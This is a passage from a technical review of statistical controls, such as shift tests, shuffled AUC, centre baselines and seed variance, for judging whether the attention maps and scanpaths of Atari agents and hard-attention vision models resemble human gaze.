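Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids the wrap by discarding frames at the ends. Yuan and Shou independently developed an equivalent test. For an attention map, it works as follows:

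1. Remove the first *r* and last *r* frames of the gaze recording.
2. Slide the full sequence of maps past what remains, from *r* frames early to *r* frames late, and compute the score at each of the 2*r* + 1 positions.
3. Count the positions, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. Call this number *B*.
4. At the 5% level, conclude that the map and gaze are related if *B*/(*r* + 1) is at most 0.05.

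Dividing by *r* + 1 keeps the false positive rate within its limit for any score, provided the shifted series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The more obvious divisor, 2*r* + 1, can produce up to twice as many false positives as intended because neighbouring shifts give nearly the same score. A game that moves through different levels isn't stationary, so it's safer to run the test within a single level.

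Harris tried the test on pairs of simulated series, each 300 steps long, with *r* = 19. A standard test that ignores autocorrelation usually found a relation between unrelated series. The shift test made this error in 10 of 1,000 cases, and it detected a real relation in 869 of 1,000.

A larger *r* is better for gaze, because the eyes may reach an object slightly before or after the map does. Suppose the score peaks when the maps shift by 4 frames, or 200 milliseconds, and falls off evenly on both sides. Shifts of 0 to 8 frames then all score at least as high as the real position, so *B* is 9. The test would miss this relation with *r* = 19, which requires *B* to be 1, but would detect it with *r* = 200, which allows *B* to be as high as 10.

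If there are enough episodes, experimenters can also swap whole sequences of maps between them, matching frames by time since the start of the game. This keeps the autocorrelation and also controls for any timing of events that the episodes share. Yuan and Shou consider such comparisons valid if the episodes are independent and come from the same process. Episodes from different players may not meet these conditions, so swaps within one player's recordings are safer.

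### Training seeds, players and episodes

All these tests check whether one trained agent's maps are related to one set of gaze recordings. They don't show whether another agent trained the same way would have similar maps, because training involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices. To learn about the training method, experimenters have to train agents with several seeds and score each one.

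Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of σ<sub>s</sub> between seeds, σ<sub>p</sub> between players and σ<sub>e</sub> between episodes by the same player. With *S* seeds, *P* players and *E* episodes in total, spread evenly over the players, the standard error of the average score is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{E}}$$

Atari-HEAD's four players recorded 471 trials, or about 24 per game. If the standard deviations across seeds, players and trials were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, five seeds would give a standard error of 0.024. Recording ten times as many trials from the same players would barely change it, but using a single seed would raise it to 0.043. An experimenter with only one seed couldn't detect this extra uncertainty from the data.

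Averaging over seeds can hide variation between them. *FoLaSim* (2026), which tests models that predict motion under different physical laws, averages five seeds within each of 16 laws, then resamples the laws to get its main intervals. One model did better on average with context, but a large part of that effect came from a single seed, and the version without context did better in three of the five seeds. In *Geometry Conditioning in an Embodied SLM* (2026), a robot policy's apparent deficit over three seeds shrank when the experimenters left out one failed training run. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained each fine-tuned version of their policy with one seed and resampled episodes to get their intervals, so the intervals don't measure how much a new training run would differ.

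Variation between players should be checked separately. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) uses Atari-HEAD to study what visual information predicts players' actions, but every player for a game appears in both its training and validation data. Its validation scores therefore don't measure how well the results carry over to new players. Experimenters can at least report an attention map's score against each player's gaze separately, although four players are too few to draw strong conclusions about players in general.

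## What the controls do to results from Atari agents

Four studies have scored Atari agents' attention maps against human attention, and each defined chance differently. *Learning to Predict Where to Look in Interactive Environments* (Mousavi, Schukat et al., 2016) appears to be the earliest. Nikulin et al. and Guo et al. followed, and Krauss and Yairi later added a centre baseline.

| Study | Agent's map | Human reference | Measures | Chance level or controls |
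|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousavi and colleagues | Built-in attention | Clicks by three people | Uniform AUC, NSS | 0.5 and 0, two saliency models |
| Nikulin and colleagues | Built-in attention | Recorded gaze | Shuffled AUC, NSS, KL | 0.5 for shuffled AUC |
| Guo and colleagues | Blur maps | Mostly modelled gaze | CC, KL | Untrained network, motion map, saliency model |
| Krauss and Yairi | Regions needed to predict the agent's actions | Modelled gaze | Share of gaze divided by share of area | 1.0, centre baseline |

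None of these chance levels comes from swapping the agent's own maps between frames.

### Clicks and saliency models

Mousavi and colleagues added an attention layer to a deep Q-network, a standard Atari agent that estimates how much reward each action will bring. The layer gives a weight to each cell of a coarse grid. Three people learned to play five games, then watched recordings of the agent at five frames a second and clicked where they thought a player should look.

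The clicks come from frames the agent itself reached, which is an advantage over most later data. But a click records a deliberate judgement about where to look, and people may look elsewhere when they play.

| Game | Agent, NSS | Agent, AUC | Graph-based saliency, AUC | Itti and Koch, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.326 | 0.787 | 0.489 | 0.453 |
| Enduro | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.578 | 0.593 |
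| Phoenix | 0.187 | 0.529 | 0.485 | 0.599 |
| Pong | 0.846 | 0.760 | 0.478 | 0.472 |
| Seaquest | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.564 | 0.540 |

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the agent did significantly better than both saliency models on all five games. But in their results for Phoenix, Itti and Koch's model scores higher than the agent on AUC and on NSS (0.267 to 0.187).

Saliency models of this kind are also easy to beat in Atari games. On Alien, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.396 for one of them, compared with 0.973 for a network trained to predict gaze. A score below 0.5 means that players mostly look at places that don't stand out visually, so an agent can beat the saliency model without following the action.

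A static map, such as a central blob, would be a harder test. The agent averaged about 0.70 on AUC and 0.74 on NSS over the five games. In Hot Dog Bush, the cooking game that Tavakoli and colleagues studied, a central blob scored 0.700 and 0.731. The games differ, so this doesn't show that a blob would match the agent here. The graph-based model gives some reason to doubt that it would, since it tends to favour the middle and still scored close to 0.5.

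But a fixed pattern can lie away from the middle. The agent scored highest on Breakout, where the paddle moves along one row, and Pong, where the paddles move up and down two columns. A map that always marked those strips might also score well. The existing clicks would be enough to test this with shuffled AUC, although each game contributes only one episode. The Phoenix episode has 575 frames, which last less than two minutes at the speed the viewers saw.

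### Five architectures on two measures

Nikulin and colleagues were the first of the four groups to use shuffled AUC. They trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran them on frames from Atari-HEAD. The gaze data were recorded from people playing the games, so the agents may never have seen some of the game states. Each input to the network spans eight frames of the original game, and the fixations from all eight count towards that input's score.

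DAQN and RS-PPO in the table below adapt attention layers from earlier agents. Sparse FLS is the main version of the design that Nikulin and colleagues propose. "Pooled" means the network adds up the weighted cells over the whole grid, so the later layers have no information about which cell a value came from. Dense FLS, which also pools, has finer cells and sharper maps. Each entry gives NSS, then shuffled AUC.

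| Architecture | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAQN | 1.344, 0.758 | 0.586, 0.527 | 0.881, 0.604 | 0.334, 0.502 | 1.899, 0.679 |
| RS-PPO | 0.947, 0.654 | 0.922, 0.552 | 0.943, 0.629 | 0.955, 0.629 | 1.775, 0.678 |
| Sparse FLS | 0.510, 0.530 | 1.588, 0.530 | 0.631, 0.520 | 0.556, 0.453 | 1.664, 0.656 |
| Sparse FLS, pooled | 0.747, 0.612 | 0.251, 0.536 | 0.621, 0.524 | 0.286, 0.486 | 1.569, 0.660 |
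| Dense FLS, pooled | 1.385, 0.698 | 0.629, 0.579 | −0.136, 0.610 | 0.797, 0.693 | −0.230, 0.419 |

Nikulin and colleagues' statement that "all models perform better than random" is true of each architecture's average over the five games, but not of every architecture in every game. On shuffled AUC, 22 of the 25 per-game averages are above 0.5. The three below it are Sparse FLS in Seaquest, with and without pooling, and Dense FLS in Space Invaders. DAQN's 0.502 in Seaquest is practically at chance.

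How many of the other differences are reliable depends on what the ± value beside each score means. The paper doesn't define it, but it is probably the variation between the five training seeds. The files that Nikulin and colleagues released are consistent with this, since they contain separate gaze results for each seed. The value can't be a standard error over frames, because scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With thousands of frames, a simple standard error would be below about 0.01, while Dense FLS has ±0.121 in Ms. Pac-Man. The value is also very unlikely to be the standard deviation over frames, because Sparse FLS has only ±0.005 in the same game, and scores for single frames vary far more than that.

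If ± is the standard deviation across seeds, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level finds 19 of the 25 entries significantly above 0.5, two significantly below it (both for Sparse FLS in Seaquest), and four not significantly different from it. If ± is the standard error, only 11 entries are significantly above 0.5 and none is significantly below. The standard deviation seems more likely, because the paper's training curves show standard deviations. Neither version of the test accounts for variation between players, because all the agents are evaluated on the same recordings.

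KL gives a further check, although the paper reports no blank-map score for it. Nikulin and colleagues blurred each fixation with a standard deviation of 5 pixels on a 160-by-210 screen. For a single fixation away from the edges, a blank map then has a KL of

$$\ln(160 \times 210) - \ln(2\pi e \cdot 5^2) \approx 10.4 - 6.1 \approx 4.4$$

Several separate fixations would lower this figure. KL is 4.418 for DAQN in Seaquest and 4.752 for pooled Sparse FLS in Enduro, so neither seems to beat a blank map on this measure, though both have positive NSS.

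### Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man

In Enduro, Sparse FLS has by far the best NSS, 1.588, but its shuffled AUC of 0.530 ranks fourth of five. This may be because players mostly look at the distant road, which stays in about the same place on the screen. A map that always marks that place scores higher on NSS but not on shuffled AUC.

This explanation is more plausible because Sparse FLS projects each cell's weight back onto the pixels that feed it, which favours the middle of the map. The standard Atari network it builds on ends in a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels in the 84-by-84 input, and a new patch starts every 8 pixels, so a pixel at the centre lies in 25 patches.

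An attention layer whose parameters are all zero gives every cell the same weight, so the painted map is the same for every frame and its shuffled AUC averages 0.5. But if gaze were spread evenly over the central 20 by 20 pixels, the map's NSS would be about 2.0, higher than any architecture achieved in Enduro.

The trained layer doesn't give every cell the same weight, so this only suggests how much the drawing method could contribute. A low ceiling could also keep shuffled AUC down in Enduro if players nearly always look at the same stretch of road. Nikulin and colleagues report neither a ceiling nor a mean-map baseline. Scoring each agent's average map on NSS would show how much of the 1.588 comes from a fixed pattern.

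The conflict is sharper in Seaquest, where Sparse FLS has a clearly positive NSS (0.556) but a shuffled AUC of 0.453, which is below chance. Taken at face value, this AUC means that the map tends to be higher where people look on other frames than where they look on the current one. In one of the paper's illustrations, which is consistent with this, the agent's attention increases when a target enters from the left near the bottom, but it doesn't respond to targets in the upper part of the screen or move with them. Dense FLS, whose map marks objects throughout the game as well as the oxygen bar, has the best shuffled AUC in Seaquest (0.693).

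Unequal weights could produce the same low score without any such failure if gaze is more central than usual on frames with many fixations. Swapping the agent's maps between frames would distinguish between the two explanations.

The measures disagree in the opposite direction for Dense FLS in Ms. Pac-Man, where NSS is −0.136 and shuffled AUC is 0.610. This can happen when a map puts a lot of weight where nobody looks. Suppose a strip covering 20% of the screen always has the value 1 and draws no gaze, the object-following region from the earlier example has the value 0.4, and everything else is 0. The strip raises the map's mean so much that NSS is −0.05. A reader who saw only the NSS would dismiss the map, even though it follows gaze well and its shuffled AUC is still 0.70.

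That may not be what happened here, because the five Dense FLS agents differ so much. With ± values of 0.188 for NSS and 0.121 for shuffled AUC, neither average is reliably different from chance. Some of the five may follow gaze closely while others do not.

The results for Space Invaders hold up best under the controls. Four of the five architectures have an NSS above 1.5 and a shuffled AUC between 0.656 and 0.679, with little variation between seeds. DAQN has a higher shuffled AUC in Breakout, at 0.758. A fixed layout can't explain these scores, but slow changes might explain part of them. The rows of aliens in Space Invaders move down the screen during a wave, and the wall in Breakout gradually disappears. Nikulin and colleagues report that Sparse FLS, after breaking several bricks near the top of the Breakout screen, keeps attending to that area even when the ball is elsewhere. Swaps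 between frames from the same stage of a game would show how much of each score remains after controlling for these slow changes.

### What an untrained network already scores

Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with five seeds on each of six games and made blur maps for 100 frames per game, sampled from a trained agent's play. Averaged over the games, the CC between these maps and the gaze predicted by the network mentioned earlier rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards.

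So more than half of the final correlation was present before the agents had learned anything. An untrained network's random filters still respond to edges and contrast, so its blur map picks out objects, which people also look at.

An untrained network is a good control for the architecture and the method of making maps. The 0.170 includes whatever those produce without learning, and the rise of 0.150 comes from training. For a built-in map like that of Sparse FLS, the same control would remove something different. An untrained attention layer might weight all cells about equally, and its painted map would then be close to the static map with a bright middle.

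But the control can't show what the agent learned in training. It can learn that the edges of the screen never affect its reward and that the area around its usual position often does. Its map would then concentrate on the region where people usually look, and CC would rise even if the map followed individual objects no better than before.

The untrained map changes with the frame, so its score of 0.170 doesn't measure layout alone either. Part of it may reflect objects that people were looking at. Subtracting the whole score would remove some genuine, frame-specific agreement and leave in any fixed pattern the agent learned.

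### Motion, contrast and the game score

Guo and colleagues used two further controls, a map of how fast each part of the image was moving and a map from Itti and Koch's saliency model. After training, the agents' maps resembled modelled gaze more than they resembled either control.

This makes it unlikely that the agents' maps only detect motion or contrast. But motion could still explain the agreement with gaze, since agents and people could both be following whatever moves. One test would be to predict gaze from the motion and saliency maps and see whether adding the agent's map improves the prediction. Neither the motion map nor the saliency map controls for a fixed screen layout, because neither is static.

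Guo and colleagues also saved each agent at ten stages of training and found that similarity to gaze rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813. For similarity to the motion map, which served as a control, the average correlation was only 0.404. The results for individual games look less clear.

| Game | Score and similarity to gaze | Score and similarity to motion |
|---|---|---|
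| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.765 |
| Frostbite | 0.791 | −0.087 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | −0.116 |

Montezuma's Revenge is missing because the agents never scored in it. In three of the other five games, motion does almost as well as gaze. Any quantity that rises steadily during training will correlate with the game score, just as drifting neural activity correlates with cryptocurrency prices. Ten checkpoints from one training run can't rule out that kind of coincidental trend.

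Comparing finished agents avoids the problem. Guo and colleagues took 24 trained models per game, from several algorithms, and found an average correlation of 0.631 between game score and similarity to gaze. Frostbite was the exception, with a correlation of 0.298 that was not significant.

The results of Nikulin and colleagues point the other way in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where Sparse FLS played best of the five architectures but had the lowest shuffled AUC. Five architectures are too few to be conclusive, but the difference in measures may explain the conflict. A fixed pattern can raise CC but not shuffled AUC. If better players attend more to the parts of the screen that are generally worth watching, CC would rise with skill even if skill had nothing to do with following gaze from frame to frame.

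### What a frame shuffle would add

A frame shuffle would compare each agent's map with the modelled gaze for a different frame of the same game. With 100 frames per game, there are 9,900 such pairs, and computing their CCs needs no further training or recording. Their average CC is the correlation that the frames' shared layout can produce.

The table shows two invented outcomes, both consistent with the published figures of 0.170 and 0.320.

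| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Published CC | 0.170 | 0.320 |
| Shuffled CC, if training taught mainly layout | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Shuffled CC, if training taught the agent to follow objects | 0.05 | 0.06 |

In the first case, matching the map to the right frame adds 0.12 both before and after training, so training only improved the map's fixed pattern. In the second, that gain rises from 0.12 before training to 0.26 after. The untrained, motion and saliency controls can't distinguish these cases.

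The shuffle is more necessary when gaze is predicted by a network than when it is recorded from people. When the input leaves the gaze position uncertain, the network's safest prediction is wherever people usually look, so its predictions may have a stronger fixed part than real gaze has. The network that Guo and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.968 and a CC of 0.562 on held-out recordings, but they compare these scores only with random predictions, not with average gaze.

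They did repeat the training analysis on human frames with recorded fixations, and report that their main conclusions held. One of the two measures was recall, the share of fixated pixels where the agent's map is above a uniform map. Recall can heavily favour a static map. The map that marks the central fifth of the screen, where 60% of gaze falls, has a recall of 0.6, and a broader map would have a higher recall. In Frostbite, recall fell as the agents' scores rose (correlation −0.46), although with ten stages this was not significant.

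### Why agreement of 0.924 between seeds is hard to read

Guo and colleagues also checked whether agents trained with different seeds had similar maps. For each frame, they correlated the five agents' maps in pairs, and the average CC was 0.924. They took this as evidence that the maps are consistent and averaged the five maps in their later comparisons.

The maps are certainly consistent, but the fixed part alone could make them so. Suppose each agent's map is the sum of a fixed part, the same for all seeds, and a part that changes with the frame. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the fixed part accounts for a share *v* of the variation across the screen, and the changing parts of two agents correlate at ρ, then

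$$\mathrm{CC} = v + (1-v)\rho$$

With *v* = 0.8, a CC of 0.924 requires ρ = 0.62, so the agents would agree fairly well about what matters on the current frame. With *v* = 0.924, ρ is 0 and they would not agree about this at all. A frame shuffle, which correlates one agent's map for a frame with another agent's map for a different frame, estimates *v* directly. Comparing untrained networks the same way would show how much the blurring method contributes.

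The published error of ±0.001 is also too small, because it was calculated as if all 6,000 values were independent. Each frame supplies ten values from only five maps, and all the frames come from six games.

### Failures and long-term rewards

A shuffle would also help diagnose failures. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps resembled modelled gaze less on these frames than on ordinary ones, which suggested that the agents had missed something. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps resembled modelled gaze more on these frames, which suggested that the agents had seen the danger but chosen badly.

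But the two sets of frames may have different chance levels. When a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, the important objects are close together, so two maps that mark them will overlap more than usual. An agent that keeps dying in the same spot would produce a set of nearly identical frames. Shuffling within each set would give each its own baseline, but it would not help with such nearly identical frames.

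A stricter control could hide a real difference in another result from Guo and colleagues. They varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent values later rewards relative to immediate ones. Agents with a value of 0.9 had the most human-like maps overall. With values closer to 1, the Breakout agents put much of their attention on the score and the number of lives, which people rarely look at. This lowers CC, but it would hardly change shuffled AUC, because few fixations from any frame land there. The finding here is about the fixed part of the map, so an ordinary measure alongside the agents' average maps would show it better.

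### A centre baseline in six games

Krauss and Yairi made their maps with the action-predicting network described earlier, which keeps only the parts of the screen it needs. They trained one version on people's play and another on an agent's. The agent's map therefore shows which parts of the screen a separate network needs to predict the agent's actions, and the agent itself may use different parts.

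On the human side they used a model of gaze over the previous three seconds, with the latest positions counting most. If Ψ<sub>i</sub> is the map's value in cell *i*, Ψ̄ is its average over all cells, and Γ<sub>i</sub> is the share of modelled gaze in that cell, the alignment score is

$$a = \frac{1}{\bar{\Psi}}\sum_i \Psi_i \Gamma_i$$

For a two-valued map, the score is *h*/*f*, where *h* is the share of gaze that falls in the marked region and *f* is the region's share of the screen. A map unrelated to gaze scores 1.0 on average if it has no preferred location, and Krauss and Yairi first used 1.0 as the chance level. But the static map of the central fifth of the screen has *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, so it scores 3.0.

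An early version of the paper gave average scores of 3.26 for the human-derived maps and 2.49 for the agent's (p = 0.00031). The current version, from November 2026, has new figures and adds a centre baseline that marks an area of the same size.

| Map | Average score over six games | Enduro |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to gaze, no preferred location | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Centre baseline | 2.92 | 5.05 |
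| Derived from the agent's play | 3.25 | – |
| Derived from people's play | 3.75 | 3.36 |

Both kinds of map score above the chance level of 1.0, but the centre baseline accounts for about 70% of the human-derived maps' advantage and about 85% of the agent maps'. The human-derived maps score higher than both the centre baseline (p = 0.159) and the agent maps (p = 0.065), but neither difference is significant.

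With only six games, a test can easily miss a real difference, and Enduro strongly influences the result. If the averages weight all games equally, the human-derived maps average about 3.8 in the other five games and the centre baseline about 2.5. So the maps may well contain information that the centre baseline lacks, except in Enduro, where that baseline is almost unbeatable.

The attention maps' lower score in Enduro isn't necessarily a fault, because marking the player's own car lowers their agreement with gaze even if the car helps to predict the next action.

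The Enduro result also helps interpret the NSS of 1.588 for Sparse FLS. The human-derived maps in the early version covered about 8% of the Enduro screen. A two-valued centre map of that size with a score of 5.05 would contain about 39% of modelled gaze and have an NSS of about 1.2. Four of the five architectures scored on recorded gaze had a lower NSS than that, which supports the suspicion that NSS in Enduro mostly reflects where the road is.

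A centre baseline still misses fixed patterns elsewhere on the screen. A small change to the alignment score would cover them all:

$$a_{\mathrm{shuffled}} = \frac{\sum_i \Psi_i \Gamma_i}{\sum_i \Psi_i \bar{\Gamma}_i}$$

Here Γ̄<sub>i</sub> is the average share of modelled gaze in cell *i* over all frames. The score now measures how much more gaze the marked region receives on this frame than it usually does. Any static map averages exactly 1.0, whichever region it marks, so 1.0 becomes a suitable chance level for a fixed layout.

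### Agents that see only where people look

Krauss and Yairi also trained new agents that could see only part of each frame. A mask let through about 16% of the network's features, chosen by either the human-derived map or modelled gaze. Another group of agents saw the reverse of the human-derived map, and a control group saw everything. Krauss and Yairi trained three agents of each kind on each of the six games. The scores below are averages, scaled so that random play is 0 and the agent with full view is 1.

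| What the agent sees | Relative game score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Regions in the human-derived map | 1.10 |
| Everything except those regions | 0.68 |
| Regions with the most modelled gaze | 0.52 |

The gain from 1.00 to 1.10 is not significant (p = 0.238), but the human-derived mask did significantly better than the other two masks. Agents that saw only the regions where people look learned poorly, and in every game except Seaquest they did worse than agents that saw the reverse of the human-derived map.

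People can play well while looking at one small region because they also use peripheral vision and memory. Guo and colleagues note that players rarely look at the character they control, so a mask based on gaze can hide it from the agent. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* reports that, across 20 Atari games, peripheral information contributed by far the most to predicting players' actions.

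The comparison between masks is not entirely even. The gaze mask switched each region fully on or off, while the human-derived mask kept graded weights, and the reversed mask let through 84% of the features instead of 16%. The comparison also lacked an agent with a fixed central window of the same size, which would show whether following people's gaze helps learning more than always seeing the middle. Krauss and Yairi caution that gaze might help more as an extra input or a soft mask than as a filter that removes everything else.

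## Policies that choose where to look and robot policies trained on gaze

In their masking experiment, Krauss and Yairi decided which parts of each frame their agents could see, but an agent with hard attention decides this itself. It sees only a small patch of the image at a time, called a glimpse, and choosing the next glimpse is one of its actions.

In a typical design, a recurrent network takes in a glimpse and its position, updates its internal state and outputs a point. The next glimpse lands at a random place near that point. After a fixed number of glimpses, the network gives its answer, such as the name of the object in the picture. Ordinary training can't pass an error signal back through a random draw, so researchers often use a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE, which changes the network's weights θ in the direction

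$$\sum_t (R-b_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\ell_{t+1}\mid h_t)$$

Here ℓ<sub>t+1</sub> is the place chosen for the next glimpse, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the network's state, *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b<sub>t</sub>* is an estimate of the usual reward. Choices that lead to correct answers become more probable.

The resulting sequence of places is called a scanpath. Anything that never falls inside a glimpse can't affect the answer, which is a guarantee that most attention maps lack. But a scanpath shows only what the network could have used, since later layers can still ignore a glimpse. It can also be as static as any map if the network visits the same places in the same order whatever the image shows.

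### Always looking at the centre

*Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compares scanpaths from a hard-attention network with human ones on 9,116 images from Gaze-CIFAR-10, a dataset of people's gaze as they recognise objects in enlarged tiny photographs. Most of the photographs have the object in the middle. The human and network scanpaths each had 12 fixations.

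Besides AUC and NSS, Pan and colleagues used two measures that take the order of fixations into account. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lines up two sequences and adds up the distances between matched fixations, so lower is better. ScanMatch scores the similarity of two sequences, so higher is better.

| Scanpath | DTW | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, compared with itself | 0.003 | 6.052 | 0.995 |
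| Always the centre | 702 | 1.145 | 0.6515 |
| Always one corner | 2,024 | −0.053 | 0.541 |
| Learned policies in the summary table | 784 to 987 | 0.291 to 0.435 | 0.651 to 0.690 |

Every learned policy in the table scores worse on DTW and NSS than a policy whose gaze never leaves the center of the image, but most score slightly better on AUC. One likely reason is that a single central fixation gives most of the image about the same value, while a dozen scattered fixations rank more of it.

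### What the Gaze Consistency Score adds back

To correct for the centre, Pan and colleagues propose a Gaze Consistency Score (GCS). They first rescale each measure *M* so that the corner policy scores 0 and the human scanpath scores 1:

$$\tilde M = \frac{M - M_{\mathrm{corner}}}{M_{\mathrm{human}} - M_{\mathrm{corner}}}$$

They then subtract the centre policy's rescaled score, average over the four measures, and add a term for human-like movement:

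$$\mathrm{GCS} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{M}\big(\tilde M - \tilde M_{\mathrm{centre}}\big) + 0.1\,e^{-d/\tau}$$

The distance *d* measures how much the model's scanpaths differ from people's on six statistics, including total path length, distance from the centre and variety of directions. The constant τ sets how quickly the credit falls as *d* grows.

The best model has a GCS of 0.029. The movement term can be as large as 0.1, so it could be more than three times the whole score. Pan and colleagues don't report the score without it, but their averages allow an estimate. Relative to the centre policy, the best model's rescaled scores are 0.066 lower on DTW, 0.122 lower on NSS and 0.065 higher on AUC. The average of these three differences and the ScanMatch difference is about −0.035. To bring that average up to zero, the model's ScanMatch score would have to be above 0.42, compared with 0.300 for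 the centre policy.

The movement term adds about 0.064 to the GCS of the model that scores highest on it, and without the term that model would score below a policy that always looks at the centre. The most accurate model classifies 65.3% of images correctly, compared with 58.5% for the model with the highest GCS, but its own GCS is only 0.006 and would be about −0.066 without the movement term.

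Pan and colleagues report that changing the movement term's weight between 0 and 0.5 doesn't alter the overall pattern. The estimates agree with this for the order of these two models. But Pan and colleagues also write that a narrow range of settings stays "meaningfully above the center baseline", and that result seems to depend on the movement term. The centre policy's own GCS isn't zero, because the exponential is always positive and gives some credit to a scanpath that never moves.

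The score's human reference also compares each scanpath with itself, a standard no second person could meet, so real differences between models look small. But 0.029 is the highest result from 36 combinations of patch size and field of view, and the main comparison used one training seed, so some of the best model's lead is probably luck.

Subtracting the centre policy also leaves other fixed habits in place. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (2021) describes a fuller baseline, which is the average gaze on the other images, and a version that treats each fixation in the sequence separately. An agent's scanpaths would need a similar control, such as comparing its scanpath for one image with people's scanpaths for other images.

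### Replacing the network's fixations

Experimenters can also test hard attention without gaze data by making the network look elsewhere and measuring how many more mistakes it makes. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) did this in *EVA* on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, using their own network, EVA, and three earlier hard-attention networks. EVA processes the sharp central patch with a convolutional network and searches more widely when its recent errors suggest that it is uncertain.

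| Network | Own fixations | Centre | Corner | Random | Own fixations, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 61.6% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 43.5% | 61.3% |
| DRAM | 62.2% | 41.6% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| MRAM | 58.3% | 44.1% | 13.6% | 48.7% | 56.9% |
| EVA | 79.8% | 57.6% | 19.6% | 70.5% | 71.3% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so a network stuck in a corner learns little about most pictures. Looking at random places works far better, and lowers EVA's accuracy by only 9.3 points. The tiny images help to explain this, since where the network looks can't matter very much if its glimpses cover nearly everything. Each glimpse has a sharp patch of 8 by 8 pixels and a coarser one of 16 by 16, on an image of 32 by 32. With 12 random glimpses, a pixel in the middle of the image has about a 97% chance of falling inside at least one coarse patch.

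The reordering test keeps the places EVA chose for an image but visits them in a random order. RAM and DRAM lose only 0.3 points, while EVA loses 8.5, which leaves its score barely higher than with random places. Pan and colleagues conclude that EVA's scanpaths encode a meaningful strategy in which order matters. That may be right, but EVA trained only on sequences in its own usual order, so an unfamiliar sequence could disrupt its memory even if the usual order had no particular merit.

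None of the four replacements distinguishes a good general routine from good choices for the particular image. Giving EVA the scanpath it chose for a different image would, because this would keep both the typical places and the typical order. If accuracy stayed near 79.8%, EVA would be following much the same routine on every image.

EVA's scanpaths also have a higher GCS than the earlier models', at 0.064. With the reference values from the earlier paper, EVA's four standard measures average about −0.02 before the movement term. A version with a pretrained network has a GCS of 0.080 and averages about 0.003, roughly the same as always looking at the centre. These estimates are uncertain because the published scores don't all fit those reference values. For example, MRAM's GCS of 0.057 would require a movement term of 0.118, above the maximum.

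Even Gazeformer, which is trained on human gaze to predict people's scanpaths, has an NSS of 0.757 on these images, well below the centre policy's 1.145.

### A fixed triangle against a learned policy

A better test of image-specific looking needs larger pictures and a sensible fixed scanpath. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) provides both. Its network takes four glimpses of each picture, the first always at the centre. Each glimpse consists of 4,096 samples, dense around the fixation and progressively sparser towards the edges, roughly as in the eye. The network stores what it has seen in a spatial memory and uses it to choose where to look next. The reward for each choice is the amount by which the new glimpse reduces the network's error.

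On ImageNet, where the network has to pick one of 1,000 categories, the first glimpse alone gives an accuracy of 58.8%. Hassler and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing the other three places, without retraining the network:

| Source of the fixations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random places | 63.3% |
| Fixed triangle around the centre | 65.3% |
| Policy trained to label every pixel of other datasets | 65.5% |
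| Most active places in the network, avoiding repeats | 66.7% |
| The network's own learned policy | 68.5% |

The triangle is the same for every image, so it splits the benefit of the learned policy in two:

$$\underbrace{68.5-63.3}_{5.2} = \underbrace{65.3-63.3}_{2.0\ \text{(fixed)}} + \underbrace{68.5-65.3}_{3.2\ \text{(image-specific)}}$$

A static routine therefore provides nearly two-fifths of the gain over looking at random places. It spreads the glimpses out and keeps them away from the edges, where part of each glimpse would fall outside the picture.

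The policies trained on other datasets choose their fixations using each ImageNet photograph, so the fixations change from image to image, but these policies were trained for a different task. They do no better than the triangle, allowing for variation between seeds. Responding to the image is evidently not enough to make a scanpath useful, and a control that only checks whether fixations change with the image would not distinguish these policies from the network's own.

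The split also depends on how the network learned. A network trained with its own policy has adapted to the glimpses that policy provides, so any replacement puts it at a disadvantage. Hassler and colleagues also trained networks on random places and gave them the same choices at test time. The table includes two segmentation tasks, in which the network labels every pixel and is scored on the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

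| Task | Network trained with | Random | Triangle | Learned policy | Triangle's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Its own policy | 63.3 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 38% |
| ImageNet | Random places | 63.7 | 65.0 | 66.3 | 50% |
| ADE20K | Its own policy | 21.7 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 46% |
| ADE20K | Random places | 21.8 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 80% |
| COCO-Stuff | Its own policy | 23.4 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 73% |
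| COCO-Stuff | Random places | 23.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 | All of it |

The fixed share is larger in every case when the network trained on random places. For segmentation, the learned policy then has almost no advantage over three fixed points. The shares for segmentation are rough, since the gains are only 0.9 to 2.6 points and scores vary by up to 0.4 between seeds. But it makes sense that covering the picture evenly would help more than choosing places cleverly when the task involves the whole picture.

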